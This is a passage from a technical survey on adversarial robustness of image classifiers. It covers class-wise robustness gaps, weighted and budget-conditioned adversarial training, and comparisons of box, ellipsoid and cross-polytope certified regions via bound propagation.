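*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found much the same with a ResNet-56, whose average robust accuracy was 48.8%. The weakest class, cat, was more than 30 points below that. The two teams disagree about standard training. Xu and colleagues attribute the robustness gap to adversarial training, because every class of their standard network fails completely at 8/255. But that budget is too large to reveal any gap, since a standard network has already lost almost all its accuracy by 4/255. Benz and colleagues found gaps between classes in standard networks, and found that adversarial training widens them. Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found significant differences between the classes' robustness distributions for most of their MNIST classifiers.

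### Why some classes are weaker

Xu and colleagues explain the widening with a model of two classes. Every feature averages η in the first class and −η in the second, and the first class has the larger variance. The best linear classifier adds up the features and compares the sum with a threshold. Even without an attack, it makes more mistakes on the higher-variance class. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε shifts every feature towards the other class, so training against the attacker amounts to solving the original problem with the averages at η − ε and −(η − ε). Bringing the averages closer together moves the best threshold towards the higher-variance class.

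Xu and colleagues' illustration has two features and a perturbation budget of 0.5. On each feature, the spread-out class has an average of 2 and a variance of 2, and the compact class has an average of −2 and a variance of 1. With these values, adversarial training moves the threshold on the sum of the features from −0.56 to −0.35. The clean error rate rises from 1.1% to 1.5% for the spread-out class and falls from 0.8% to 0.5% for the compact class. In the real networks, no class improves. To reproduce that, they add many weak features that an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training then raises both error rates, but the spread-out class's rises more.

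Benz and colleagues attribute a class's weakness to the presence of a similar class, such as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, which groups its 100 classes into 20 families, most confusions occur within a family. They also found similar patterns of class accuracies across architectures, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical patterns) above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.92 among adversarially trained ImageNet models. Changing the optimizer made even less difference. These results suggest that the weakness comes from the data rather than the network. This explanation also fits Xu's model, since a spread-out class is more likely to overlap its neighbours.

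The results for deer are hard to explain by how difficult each class is in general. The standard network makes fewer mistakes on deer than on dogs, yet both adversarially trained networks are less robust on deer. The ranking of classes also depends on how the images are changed. Benz and colleagues found that cats were the weakest class under attack, but dogs were the weakest under most natural corruptions, such as frost and pixelation.

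More recent models have the same weak classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of them and dog in the other four. The score is √(π/2) times the gap between the network's confidence in the correct class and its confidence in the most likely wrong class, or zero if the wrong class has higher confidence. Shah and colleagues call the score a certified lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It can't be a valid bound for an individual image without a limit on how fast confidence falls, because multiplying all the network's raw outputs by ten changes the score without moving the boundary. The ranking of classes still shows where the networks are confident.

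They also report that robustness differs more between classes in more robust models, but this is true only of absolute gaps. The model with the highest robust accuracy, 82%, has a gap of 0.33 between its best and worst classes, while a model with 69% has a gap of 0.23. However, the weakest class scores 0.28 in the first model and 0.02 in the second. The Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality, is 0.14 for the first and 0.33 for the second. Across the models, the coefficient tends to fall as robust accuracy rises.

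### An attacker who chooses the images

Average robust accuracy is the failure rate of an attacker who picks test images at random. Against Xu's ResNet-18, that attacker fails 45% of the time, but an attacker who targets only cats fails 17% of the time with the same perturbations. An attacker who knows the model fully and can choose any image never has to fail, so a useful measure has to limit how selective the attacker can be.

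Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, let the attacker favour weak images to an adjustable degree. Each attacked image gets the weight e^(−αm), where the confidence margin m is the network's confidence in the correct class minus its highest confidence in any other. The margin runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the network's prediction is wrong. It is a difference in confidence, whereas a directional margin is a distance. At α = 0 all images count equally, and at α = 2 a confidently wrong image counts up to 55 times as much as a confidently correct one.

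Adversarial training with these weights becomes

minimize over θ the sum, over training pairs (x, y), of max over δ in S of e^(−αm) · L(θ, x + δ, y),

where m is the margin at x + δ and the rest is the usual min–max problem. As in ordinary adversarial training, PGD searches for each perturbation, but both the search and the update of the network use the weighted loss. With only two classes, the weight does not affect the PGD steps, because whatever lowers confidence in the correct class raises the loss and the weight together. The main effect is on the update, where images that the attack has already flipped pull hardest. Zeng and colleagues describe the weights as learned, but the only new parameter is α, which they set by hand.

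For testing, they divide each image's weight by the total and treat the result as the probability that the attacker picks that image. One measure is the average accuracy under ordinary PGD perturbations, weighted by these probabilities. (The printed formula also divides by the number of images, which would make the result close to zero.) A harsher measure also uses the weighted loss to create the perturbations. The percentages below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs on the original and the attacked image.

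| Training | All images equal | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 2, weighted perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3 | 25.1 | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| PGD, weighted | 49.5 | 26.5 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| TRADES | 53.4 | 33.4 | 19.8 | 17.1 |
| TRADES, weighted | 54.1 | 36.4 | 23.6 | 19.8 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall from 53.38% to 19.78%, is for TRADES. Ordinary PGD training falls further, from 49.29% to 11.66%. On MNIST, PGD training falls from 94% to 35% and TRADES from 96% to 52%. Weighted training recovers 10 and 15 points of these losses, respectively.

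These falls are large because the weights rise steeply as the margin falls. If half of the attacked images have a margin of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, unweighted accuracy is 50%, while weighted accuracy at α = 2 is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, even though the perturbations are no stronger. The measure also favours less confident networks. Shrinking all the outputs towards equal confidence brings every margin close to zero, which makes the weights nearly equal and returns weighted accuracy to close to the unweighted figure without changing any predicted labels. A difference in weighted accuracy between two networks can therefore reflect their confidence as well as their robustness. Zeng and colleagues also tested an attacker whose choice of images could differ only by a limited amount from random selection, and weighted training again gave the lower loss.

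### Budgets and weights chosen during training

Loss weights and training budgets can also vary by class. Xu and colleagues repeatedly measured each class's errors on held-out images, then raised the weight or the budget of any class that lagged too far behind, with budgets capped at 16/255. Using both raised the robust accuracy of the worst class from 17% to 31% and the average from 44% to 47%, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Increasing the weight on attacks against deer made deer harder to attack but easier to misclassify without an attack. Increasing the budget for deer also made them harder to attack, without that side effect.

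Benz and colleagues adjusted only the weights. The weakest class gained about 7 points of robust accuracy, but the average fell more, from 48.8% to 40.2%.

Research on the problem continues, and Shah and colleagues list several methods from 2025, including one that penalizes the largest singular value of the table of class confusions under attack. Reporting has also improved. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) gives worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, together with the standard deviation of the class accuracies divided by their average. For Xu's ResNet-18 that ratio is about 0.35. On CIFAR-100 the paper reports accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes instead of the worst class, partly because 100 test images per class are too few to estimate the lowest accuracy reliably.

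Other methods choose a budget for each training image, because a fixed budget may be too large for an image near the boundary, where the attacked version may look like another class, and needlessly small for one far inside its own class. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's prediction on a correctly classified image, then trains the network on an attack of about that length, up to a cap. The attack grows as training moves the boundary away from the image. MMA trains on misclassified images without attacking them. The one MMA model in Shah's comparison has the lowest robust accuracy of the 17, at 66%, and cat is its weakest class too. This is weak evidence against the method, because the models also differ in size, age and training data.

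Zeng and colleagues reproduced another such method, instance adaptive adversarial training. It reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 48.3% robust accuracy, compared with 82.0% and 49.3% for training with a fixed perturbation budget. For many uses, gaining almost seven points of clean accuracy is worth losing one point of robust accuracy, but this result doesn't show that the most vulnerable images became safer.

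Geometry-aware reweighting keeps the perturbation budget fixed and counts how many PGD steps it takes to change the network's prediction for each image. Images that need few steps get large weights in training. The method did very well against ordinary PGD, but attacks that multiplied the network's outputs by a constant before computing gradients removed much of the apparent gain. This rescaling gives the attacker more useful gradients without changing the predicted labels, so part of the measured robustness came from ordinary PGD failing to find adversarial examples that existed within the budget.

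Zeng et al.'s weighted training also lost some of its advantage against a stronger attack, though its advantage was smaller to begin with. When they replaced the usual PGD loss with one based on the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival, robust accuracy fell from 49.3% to 45.6% for ordinary PGD training and from 49.5% to 45.6% for weighted PGD training, which erased the difference. Under selection with α = 1, the weighted version's lead shrank from 1.4 points to 0.9. The main table lists this network as trained with α = 2, but the appendix gives identical figures for α = 0.1, at which the largest possible weight is only 1.22 times the smallest, which would explain the small effect. In any case, leads of about a point between single training runs mean little. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that MNIST models with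 nearly equal accuracy differ widely in certified robustness when only the random seed changes.

### One network for many budgets

A network trained at one budget does poorly at others, so a defender who wants good accuracy at five budgets would normally train five networks. Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network (TCN) instead takes the expected budget as a second input. A small added network converts the budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's intermediate layers, which adds 4.6% to the parameters. During training, the algorithm draws a budget at random, with extra weight on zero, attacks the image within that budget, and gives the network the same budget as its second input.

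The results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, in percent, depend heavily on who knows the budget:

| Network | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, each trained for its budget | 95.1 | 86.8 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 43.1 |
| TCN, setting matched to the attack | 93.9 | 87.5 | 80.5 | 66.4 | 45.2 |
| TCN, setting fixed at 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 |
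| TCN, setting fixed at zero | 93.9 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 44.9 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary training at 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary training with random budgets | 87.6 | 83.8 | 78.6 | 67.0 | 39.2 |

The matched row combines five settings, so no single setting achieves both 93.9% accuracy on clean images and 45.2% at 8/255. A defender who chooses the setting for clean images has 11.7% robust accuracy against an attacker who uses 8/255. Hou and Liu acknowledge that the network needs the threat level as an input and leave detecting an unknown level to future work.

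With the setting fixed at 8/255, no such knowledge is necessary, and the network is still more accurate than one given ordinary training at 8/255, by 3.4 points on clean images and 2.1 points under the strongest attack. Compared with a network given ordinary training on random budgets, it is equally accurate on clean images and 6 points more accurate at 8/255. These gains do not carry over to every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, a WideResNet version with matched settings reached 21.8% at 8/255, while a network trained only for that budget reached 39.6%.

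## How to compare certified regions of different shapes

A training budget chosen for each image still allows equal changes in every direction. A certificate can instead cover a box or an ellipsoid with a different half-width for each feature, but a single radius then no longer describes the region. In the linear example, with weights 4 and 1 and a score of 2, one valid certificate covers changes of up to 0.4 in both features. Another covers changes of up to 0.25 in feature 1 and 1 in feature 2. Each covers changes that the other does not, so which one is better depends on how they are compared.

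### Radius, containment and volume

The most cautious comparison uses the certified radius, the radius of the largest norm ball inside the region. For a box, that ball is a cube whose half-width equals the smallest half-width of the box, so the uniform box has the larger certified radius, 0.4 to 0.25. The same rule holds for the largest ℓ₂ ball in an ellipsoid and for the largest ℓ₁ ball in a generalized cross-polytope (the diamond-shaped ℓ₁ ball stretched separately along each axis). The rule applies only when the norm matches the shape. For example, the largest cube inside an ℓ₂ ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions has a half-width of only about 1/55.

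In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) propose a superset test. One certificate is superior to another if both certify the same class for the input and the first one's region strictly contains the second's. For two boxes, or two ellipsoids with axes along the features, this means comparing half-widths one by one. If the other region is a ball, the smallest half-width must be at least the ball's radius. A certificate that passes the test still covers every change the old one covered. But the test often can't rank two certificates, including the two boxes above.

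Comparing volumes always gives an answer. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) searches for the box with the largest product of half-widths and reports their geometric mean. Eiras and colleagues use the same quantity for ellipsoids and cross-polytopes and call it the proxy radius. It equals the ordinary radius when all half-widths are equal. The uneven box is larger by this measure, at 0.5 compared with 0.4.

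Eiras and colleagues combine these comparisons by trying to maximize the proxy radius while keeping the smallest half-width at least as large as the best radius available with isotropic noise. In practice, they solve a relaxed version of this problem.

### The volume formulas

Stretching a region by a factor a along one axis multiplies its volume by a. The volume of each shape is therefore the volume of the corresponding unit ball times the product of the half-widths. With d features, half-widths a₁ to a_d and their product P, the formulas are:

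| Region | Condition on a change δ | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Box | every δᵢ/aᵢ lies between −1 and 1 | 2ᵈ · P |
| Ellipsoid | the squares of all δᵢ/aᵢ add up to at most 1 | π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · P |
| Generalized cross-polytope | the absolute values of all δᵢ/aᵢ add up to at most 1 | 2ᵈ / d! · P |

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions, with Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers. Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, give one formula for all three:

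(2Γ(1 + 1/p))ᵈ / Γ(1 + d/p) · P,

where p is 1 for the cross-polytope and 2 for the ellipsoid, and grows without limit for the box.

Rotation does not change volume, so the ellipsoid formula also applies to tilted ellipsoids if the half-widths are measured along their own axes. Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues (2023), in *RANCER*, certify such regions. (Their printed proxy radius multiplies the variances of the smoothing noise along the rotated axes, where the half-widths call for the square roots of those variances.)

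The proxy radius leaves out the constants in front of P, so it can only be used to compare regions of the same type with the same number of features, as Hong and colleagues point out. In high dimensions, the constants differ greatly between shapes. With 3,072 features, to match the volume of a cube, an ℓ₂ ball needs a radius 27 times the cube's half-width, and an ℓ₁ ball needs a radius about 1,130 times the half-width.

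### The linear example

Inside a box, the worst change lowers both features to their limits and reduces the score by 4a₁ + a₂. The box is safe as long as this is no more than 2, and at exactly 2 one corner touches the boundary. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the largest box has 4a₁ = a₂ = 1, which gives half-widths of 0.25 and 1.

With d features, the same argument gives feature i a half-width of s/(d|wᵢ|), where s is the score and wᵢ is the feature's weight. The proxy radius is then s/(dG) and the half-width of the best uniform box is s/(dA), where G and A are the geometric and arithmetic means of the absolute weights. The gain is A/G, which here is 2.5/2 = 1.25.

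For an ellipsoid, the worst change reduces the score by √(16a₁² + a₂²). The product a₁a₂ is largest when 4a₁ = a₂ = √2, which gives a gain of 1.46, the root-mean-square weight divided by the geometric mean of the weights. For a cross-polytope, the worst change uses a single feature and reduces the score by the larger of 4a₁ and a₂. The product is largest when both equal 2, which gives a gain of 2, the largest weight divided by the geometric mean.

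| Region | Half-widths | Area | Proxy radius | Radius of the largest ball in the same norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform box | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest box | 0.25 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Disc | 0.485 and 0.485 | 0.74 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Largest axis-aligned ellipsoid | 0.354 and 1.414 | 1.57 | 0.707 | 0.354 |
| Uniform diamond | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest stretched diamond | 0.5 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

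The box and the ellipsoid both gained area, but their protection in feature 1 shrank by 38% and 27% respectively. Lowering feature 1 by 0.3 would still not change the label, but the largest box no longer certifies this. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off with a small neural network trained on two-dimensional points in ten classes. The uneven boxes covered more area than the uniform ones, but often by extending further in one feature and less far in the other. They also note that the largest box has the same shape at every input when the boundary is linear, so the gain in the example is 1.25 whatever the score.

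A non-uniform region can have a much larger volume than a uniform one even when the classifier's weights are random. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 features, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. The arithmetic mean of the absolute weights is then about 1.51 times the geometric mean, so the largest box has a proxy radius 51% above the uniform one. For the ellipsoid the gain is 89%. But the largest weight is typically about 3.7 standard deviations in absolute value, and the half-width for that feature falls to about 22% of the uniform value in the box and 27% in the ellipsoid. A proxy radius 50% larger than a ball's is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to ignore irrelevant features.

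### When a region can grow for free

For a linear classifier with no zero weight, no larger certified box contains the largest certified uniform box. Let s be the score and h the half-width of that uniform box, so that h times the sum of the absolute weights equals s. Any box that contains it has half-widths of at least h. If one of them exceeds h, the worst change within the box reduces the score by more than s, so part of the box lies across the decision boundary.

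The proof for axis-aligned ellipsoids is almost the same. If r is the radius of the best ball, r times the length of the weight vector equals s. An ellipsoid that contains this ball has half-widths aᵢ of at least r. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i, the worst change within the ellipsoid reduces the score by √(Σwᵢ²aᵢ²). If any half-width exceeds r, this reduction is more than s. So under the condition that Eiras and colleagues impose, the best axis-aligned ellipsoid for such a classifier is the ball itself.

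The uniform box and the ball both touch the boundary at a point where every feature has changed, so extending either of them along any feature pushes it across. The diamond touches the boundary at a corner where only feature 1 has changed. Its half-width in feature 2 can therefore grow from 0.5 to 2 without the diamond crossing the boundary, and the stretched diamond passes the superset test. Real networks can behave similarly. In the ℓ₁ results of Eiras and colleagues on ImageNet, the average proxy radius doubled while the average certified radius hardly changed.

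Tilting the ellipsoid also removes the obstacle. One axis lies along the shortest route to the boundary, with a half-width of 0.485, and the other runs parallel to the boundary, with any half-width L. Moving parallel to the boundary does not change the score, so the worst reduction is still √17 × 0.485 = 2, however large L is. The ellipsoid contains the disc whenever L is at least 0.485. The ellipsoid's proxy radius, √(0.485L), grows without limit as L increases and is about 7 when L is 100.

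The boundary's curvature limits how long the ellipsoid can be. If the boundary bends around the input like part of a circle of radius R, and the nearest point is at distance r, the ellipsoid stays inside only if its half-length L is at most √(rR). With R = 100r, the ellipsoid can be ten times as long as it is wide. With R = r, the circle is centred on the input and the best ellipse is a disc. Eiras and colleagues show both cases in a two-dimensional dataset whose classes differ in their distance from the origin. Near one input, the boundary bends so much that the best ellipse is almost a disc, while near another the ellipse is considerably larger.

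Finding the right rotation for an image takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, each certified image needs its own 3,072 × 3,072 rotation matrix, which has 9.4 million entries. Rumezhak and colleagues take the axes from the second derivatives of the loss at the input instead of searching over all rotations. This gives the right axes for a two-class linear classifier with the usual logistic loss, because the loss curves only along the weight vector, so one axis is perpendicular to the decision boundary and the others are parallel to it.

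The proofs above compare regions for one fixed classifier. In randomized smoothing, the shape of the noise helps determine the voting classifier, so changing the shape can move the decision boundary. This allowed Eiras and colleagues to obtain ellipsoids whose inner balls were often larger than the best balls from isotropic noise. On CIFAR-10, they found that the smallest noise level was about the same in both methods, but the votes were more decisive under anisotropic noise. A two-class linear classifier gets no such benefit, because Gaussian noise centred on the input does not move its boundary.

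### What volume can hide

Volume exaggerates improvements in high dimensions. If the proxy radius of a region with 3,072 features grows by a factor of 1.2, the volume grows by a factor of 1.2³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁴³. Taking the 3,072nd root of the volume restores a sensible scale, but the result barely changes when the region is very narrow in one direction. If 3,071 half-widths are 0.5 and one is 0.0005, the proxy radius is 0.499, but the certified radius is 0.0005. An attacker who can choose any direction will try the shortest axis, where the certificate covers about a thousandth of the proxy radius.

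Features that the model ignores can increase a region's volume without limit, because changing them never affects the label. Restricting the region to possible inputs only partly helps. For example, a model might ignore half the pixels in an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Raising the region's half-widths for those pixels from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the proxy radius by 3.2 and the volume of a CIFAR-10 region by 10¹⁵³⁶, but the model is still as easy to attack through the other pixels.

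Extra volume doesn't necessarily help against random noise either. If independent noise with standard deviation τ is added to both features in the linear example, the change lies inside the largest axis-aligned ellipsoid when (δ₁/0.354)² + (δ₂/1.414)² is at most 1. This sum averages 8τ² + 0.5τ² = 8.5τ². The corresponding average for the disc is also 8.5τ², although the disc has less than half the area. The two averages are equal for every linear classifier with no zero weight. With thousands of features and no small group of dominant weights, the sum stays close to its average, so noise stays inside the ellipsoid and the ball up to about the same τ, and most of the ellipsoid's extra volume is where isotropic noise almost never falls.

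There is also a risk of unfair comparisons in published results. The geometric mean of the half-widths is never smaller than the smallest of them, so an uneven region always scores better by proxy radius than by certified radius, while a ball scores the same by both. Hong and colleagues call the proxy radius an auxiliary measure and not a formal guarantee, and they report both. Their headline improvement on ImageNet, 121% over the best earlier method, uses the proxy radius for their own regions and the ordinary radius for the balls of that earlier method. By certified radius it is 100%. (Whether their way of choosing the noise gives valid certificates at all is a separate question.)

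### When the extra volume is useful

Eiras and colleagues show CIFAR-10 images with barely visible changes that lie outside the best certified ball but inside the certified ellipsoid. Only the ellipsoid guarantees that these changes cannot alter the label. In this sense, volume describes how much of the safe set a certificate covers, even if it is a poor measure of security against an attacker who can choose any direction.

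The difference matters in practice when the attacker faces restrictions. If the attacker in the linear example cannot change feature 1, the disc certifies changes of up to 0.485 in feature 2, the largest axis-aligned ellipsoid certifies up to 1.414, and the stretched diamond certifies up to 2, which is the most the classifier tolerates.

Volume also has an advantage when features have no common unit, as with age and income. Suppose feature 2 is measured in units four times as large, which divides every change in it by four. The uniform box now has half-widths of 0.4 and 0.1, and the largest box has 0.25 and 0.25. The uniform box's smallest half-width has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, while the largest box's is still 0.25, so the ranking by certified radius has reversed. Both areas have shrunk by a factor of four, so the ranking by volume is unchanged. Changing units doesn't affect the result of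 the superset test either.

If the attacker's budget for each feature is known, the right test of a certified region is whether it contains every change the attacker can make, not its volume or ordinary certified radius. For a box, the useful measure is therefore the smallest ratio of half-width to budget across the features. In the original units, with budgets of 0.2 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2, the largest box exceeds both budgets by at least 25%, while the uniform box covers only half of the budget for feature 2. With a budget of 0.35 for each feature, the uniform box is sufficient and the largest box is not.

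## Certifying a box with a separate bound for each input feature

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the largest safe box directly from the weights. A neural network has no such formula, and checking even one box can take a very long time. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the network's exact worst case with a bound that is quick to compute. They adjust the box's half-widths, one per feature, to make its volume as large as that bound allows.

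### Bounds from layer to layer

Bound propagation carries the limits on the inputs through the network one layer at a time. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does. If feature i can change by up to aᵢ either way and has weight wᵢ, the sum can change by up to |w₁|a₁ + |w₂|a₂ + … either way, and the sign of each weight determines which end of its feature's range is worst, as *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025) explains. This step is no harder when the aᵢ differ than when they are equal.

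Applying the ReLU to a unit's lowest and highest possible sums then gives the range of its output, and these ranges are the input limits for the next layer. This simple method takes little compute, but it treats the units as independent even when they depend on the same features.

A second method keeps track of the shared features by enclosing each ReLU between two parallel lines. Suppose a unit's sum z can run from l to u. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, then

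kz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ kz + m, with k = u/(u − l) and m = −ul/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin. The output is therefore kz plus an unknown error between 0 and m. Substituting this expression layer by layer turns the score into a linear function of the input features plus weighted errors, so effects that reach the score by different routes can cancel.

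Neither method is always better. Liu and colleagues show this with two tiny networks whose features start equal and can each change by up to ε. If the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its true range is 0 to 2ε. The simple method gives exactly this range, while the parallel lines give −ε to 2ε. If the output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the true range is again 0 to 2ε, but the parallel lines are exact and the simple method gives 0 to 4ε. The full algorithm runs both methods at every unit and keeps the tighter limits.

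### A small network by hand

Take a network with two features and two hidden units, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the features:

z₁ = 3 + 2δ₁ + δ₂

z₂ = −2δ₁ + δ₂

score = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) − 1

The score at the unchanged input is 2. If the box has half-widths 0.2 and 0.8, each sum can change by up to 2 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.2, so z₁ lies between 1.8 and 4.2 and z₂ between −1.2 and 1.2.

The simple method combines the lowest ReLU(z₁) with the highest ReLU(z₂) and gets 1.8 − 1.2 − 1 = −0.4, which certifies nothing. But these two values cannot occur together, because one occurs when feature 2 is at its lowest and the other when it is at its highest.

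With parallel lines, z₁ needs no approximation because it is always positive. For z₂, k is 0.5 and m is 0.6, so ReLU(z₂) is at most 0.5z₂ + 0.6. Substituting this gives

score ≥ 1.4 + 3δ₁ + 0.5δ₂.

The right-hand side is lowest when δ₁ = −0.2 and δ₂ = −0.8, where it equals 0.4, so the box is safe. The true minimum is 0.8, so the method loses half of the remaining margin.

The same steps with half-widths a₁ and a₂ give a lower bound of 2 − 4a₁ − a₂, as long as z₁ stays positive. This bound happens to match the one for the earlier linear classifier with weights 4 and 1, so the largest box it certifies again has half-widths 0.25 and 1. The largest safe box for this network has half-widths 0.5 and 1.

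The lower bound falls by 4 for each unit of a₁. Three of those four come from the wider range of feature 1, and one comes from the larger error m. In a bigger network, l, u, k and m are also explicit formulas in the half-widths, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the final bound with respect to each half-width. At the few points where a formula switches from one case to another, a one-sided derivative is enough. The derivatives show which of the 784 half-widths to widen in a non-uniform box around an MNIST digit, whereas a uniform box has a single half-width that binary search can find.

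### Growing the box

Let L be the lowest possible score of the correct class according to the bounds, and Uⱼ the highest possible score of a rival class j. The problem is to

maximize log a₁ + log a₂ + … + log a_d, subject to vⱼ = L − Uⱼ − t ≥ 0 for every rival j,

where t is a small positive constant. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms also maximizes the volume, and it is numerically more stable than multiplying hundreds of small numbers.

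Liu and colleagues solve this with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns the constraints into penalties. It minimizes

−Σ log aᵢ + Σ [λⱼ(vⱼ − yⱼ) + (ρ/2)(vⱼ − yⱼ)²].

The slack variable yⱼ = max(0, vⱼ + λⱼ/ρ) absorbs any surplus, so that a comfortably satisfied constraint costs nothing. Each round has two steps:

1. Hold the multipliers λⱼ and the penalty strength ρ fixed, and improve the half-widths by gradient descent.
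2. Add ρ(vⱼ − yⱼ) to each λⱼ, starting from zero in the first round. A violated constraint makes its multiplier more negative, so the same violation costs more in the next round.

The penalty weight ρ may grow between rounds, but it can stay moderate because the multipliers also help enforce the constraints. A method with penalties alone would need an ever larger ρ, which makes the gradients unstable.

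If the search ends slightly outside the permitted set, the algorithm repeatedly multiplies all the half-widths by 0.99 until every constraint holds. In the small network, if the search stopped at half-widths of 0.26 and 1.04, the lower bound would be −0.08. Four multiplications would shrink them to 0.2498 and 0.999, which the bound certifies (ignoring t). The certificate depends only on the final check of the constraints, so it is valid even if a poor search makes the box small.

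### Results on images

Liu and colleagues tested fully connected networks with three hidden layers, with and without adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. The table gives the average half-width of the uniform box, the average geometric mean of the non-uniform box's half-widths, and their ratio.

| Dataset, units per layer | Normal: uniform | Normal: non-uniform | Gain | Adversarially trained: uniform | Adversarially trained: non-uniform | Gain |
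|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| MNIST, 300 | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| MNIST, 500 | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

Both boxes in each pair come from the same bounding algorithm, so the gain is due to shape alone. A large gain can still matter little in practice. One step of an 8-bit image is 0.0078 on this scale, and even the non-uniform box for the normal SVHN network averages less than that.

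The normal MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks gain less than a linear classifier with random weights, whose figure was 1.51. This is probably because the bounds sum absolute weights over hundreds of hidden units, which evens out the differences between pixels.

Adversarial training changes the distribution of the half-widths. For one MNIST image and the 300-unit network, the half-widths of some pixels reached 0.4, four times the maximum perturbation used in training, while the best uniform half-width was 0.057. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks rely on fewer pixels. The data are consistent with this, but extra volume that comes from pixels the network ignores does not protect it. The average uniform half-width also rose from 0.031 to 0.051, which is better evidence of robustness.

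The half-widths can also be drawn as an image. For a network that tells the digit 1 from the digit 7, this image looks like noise after normal training. After adversarial training, the half-widths are small where a 7 has its horizontal stroke and a 1 has nothing, and large along the vertical stroke that both digits share. The images for 3 against 8 and for 1 against 2 show similar patterns.

### Do all images have the same weak pixels?

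These maps look alike from one image to the next. For the 300-unit MNIST network, the cosine similarity between the half-widths for two images averages 0.977 after normal training and 0.996 after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues interpret the shared pattern as an image-independent measure of each pixel's robustness.

A cosine close to 1 can be misleading here because half-widths are all positive. Liu and colleagues note that two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 score about 0.75. If the numbers varied by only 15% around their average, unrelated lists would score 0.978.

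The half-widths are not that even, though, because otherwise the non-uniform boxes would gain almost nothing over the uniform ones. As a rough estimate, unrelated patterns would have a similarity of about 1 divided by the square of the gain if the bound fell linearly as the half-widths grew and the logarithms of the half-widths followed a bell curve. That is 0.78 for the normal network and 0.13 for the adversarially trained one. So the images share a pattern, and the evidence is much stronger after adversarial training. However, the least similar pair of images scores only 0.50 for the normal network (0.91 after adversarial training), and on Fashion-MNIST adversarial training slightly lowers the average similarity, from 0.981 to 0.975.

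Some of the similarity may come from the method, since the half-widths enter the bounds through the same first-layer weights for every image. Liu and colleagues also infer that the boundary's normals lie in a small subspace, which is consistent with the work on universal perturbations. The boxes are weak evidence for this because their shapes don't depend on the signs of the normals' components. For example, linear boundaries with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their largest boxes have the same shape.

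### Where the method falls short

The bounds get looser as networks get deeper and boxes get larger. The parallel lines enclose twice the area of the triangle that is the smallest convex region around the ReLU, and the errors accumulate over the layers. The constraint is also stricter than necessary because it compares the lowest score of one class with the highest score of another, even if no single input produces both. A feature that raises both scores equally cannot change the label, but it still makes the constraint harder to satisfy.

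Computation is another limit. For a network with N layers of n units each, the parallel-line bounds take on the order of N²n³ operations, compared with Nn² for the simple method, and the search recomputes the bounds at every step. Liu and colleagues suggest starting the search from the shape found for other images, or using a faster approximate bound during the search and the strict one only at the end.

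The sides of the box also stay parallel to the feature axes, so the box cannot stretch along a slanted decision boundary as a tilted ellipsoid can. Liu and colleagues propose tilted boxes as future work.

### Verifiers that accept a range for each input

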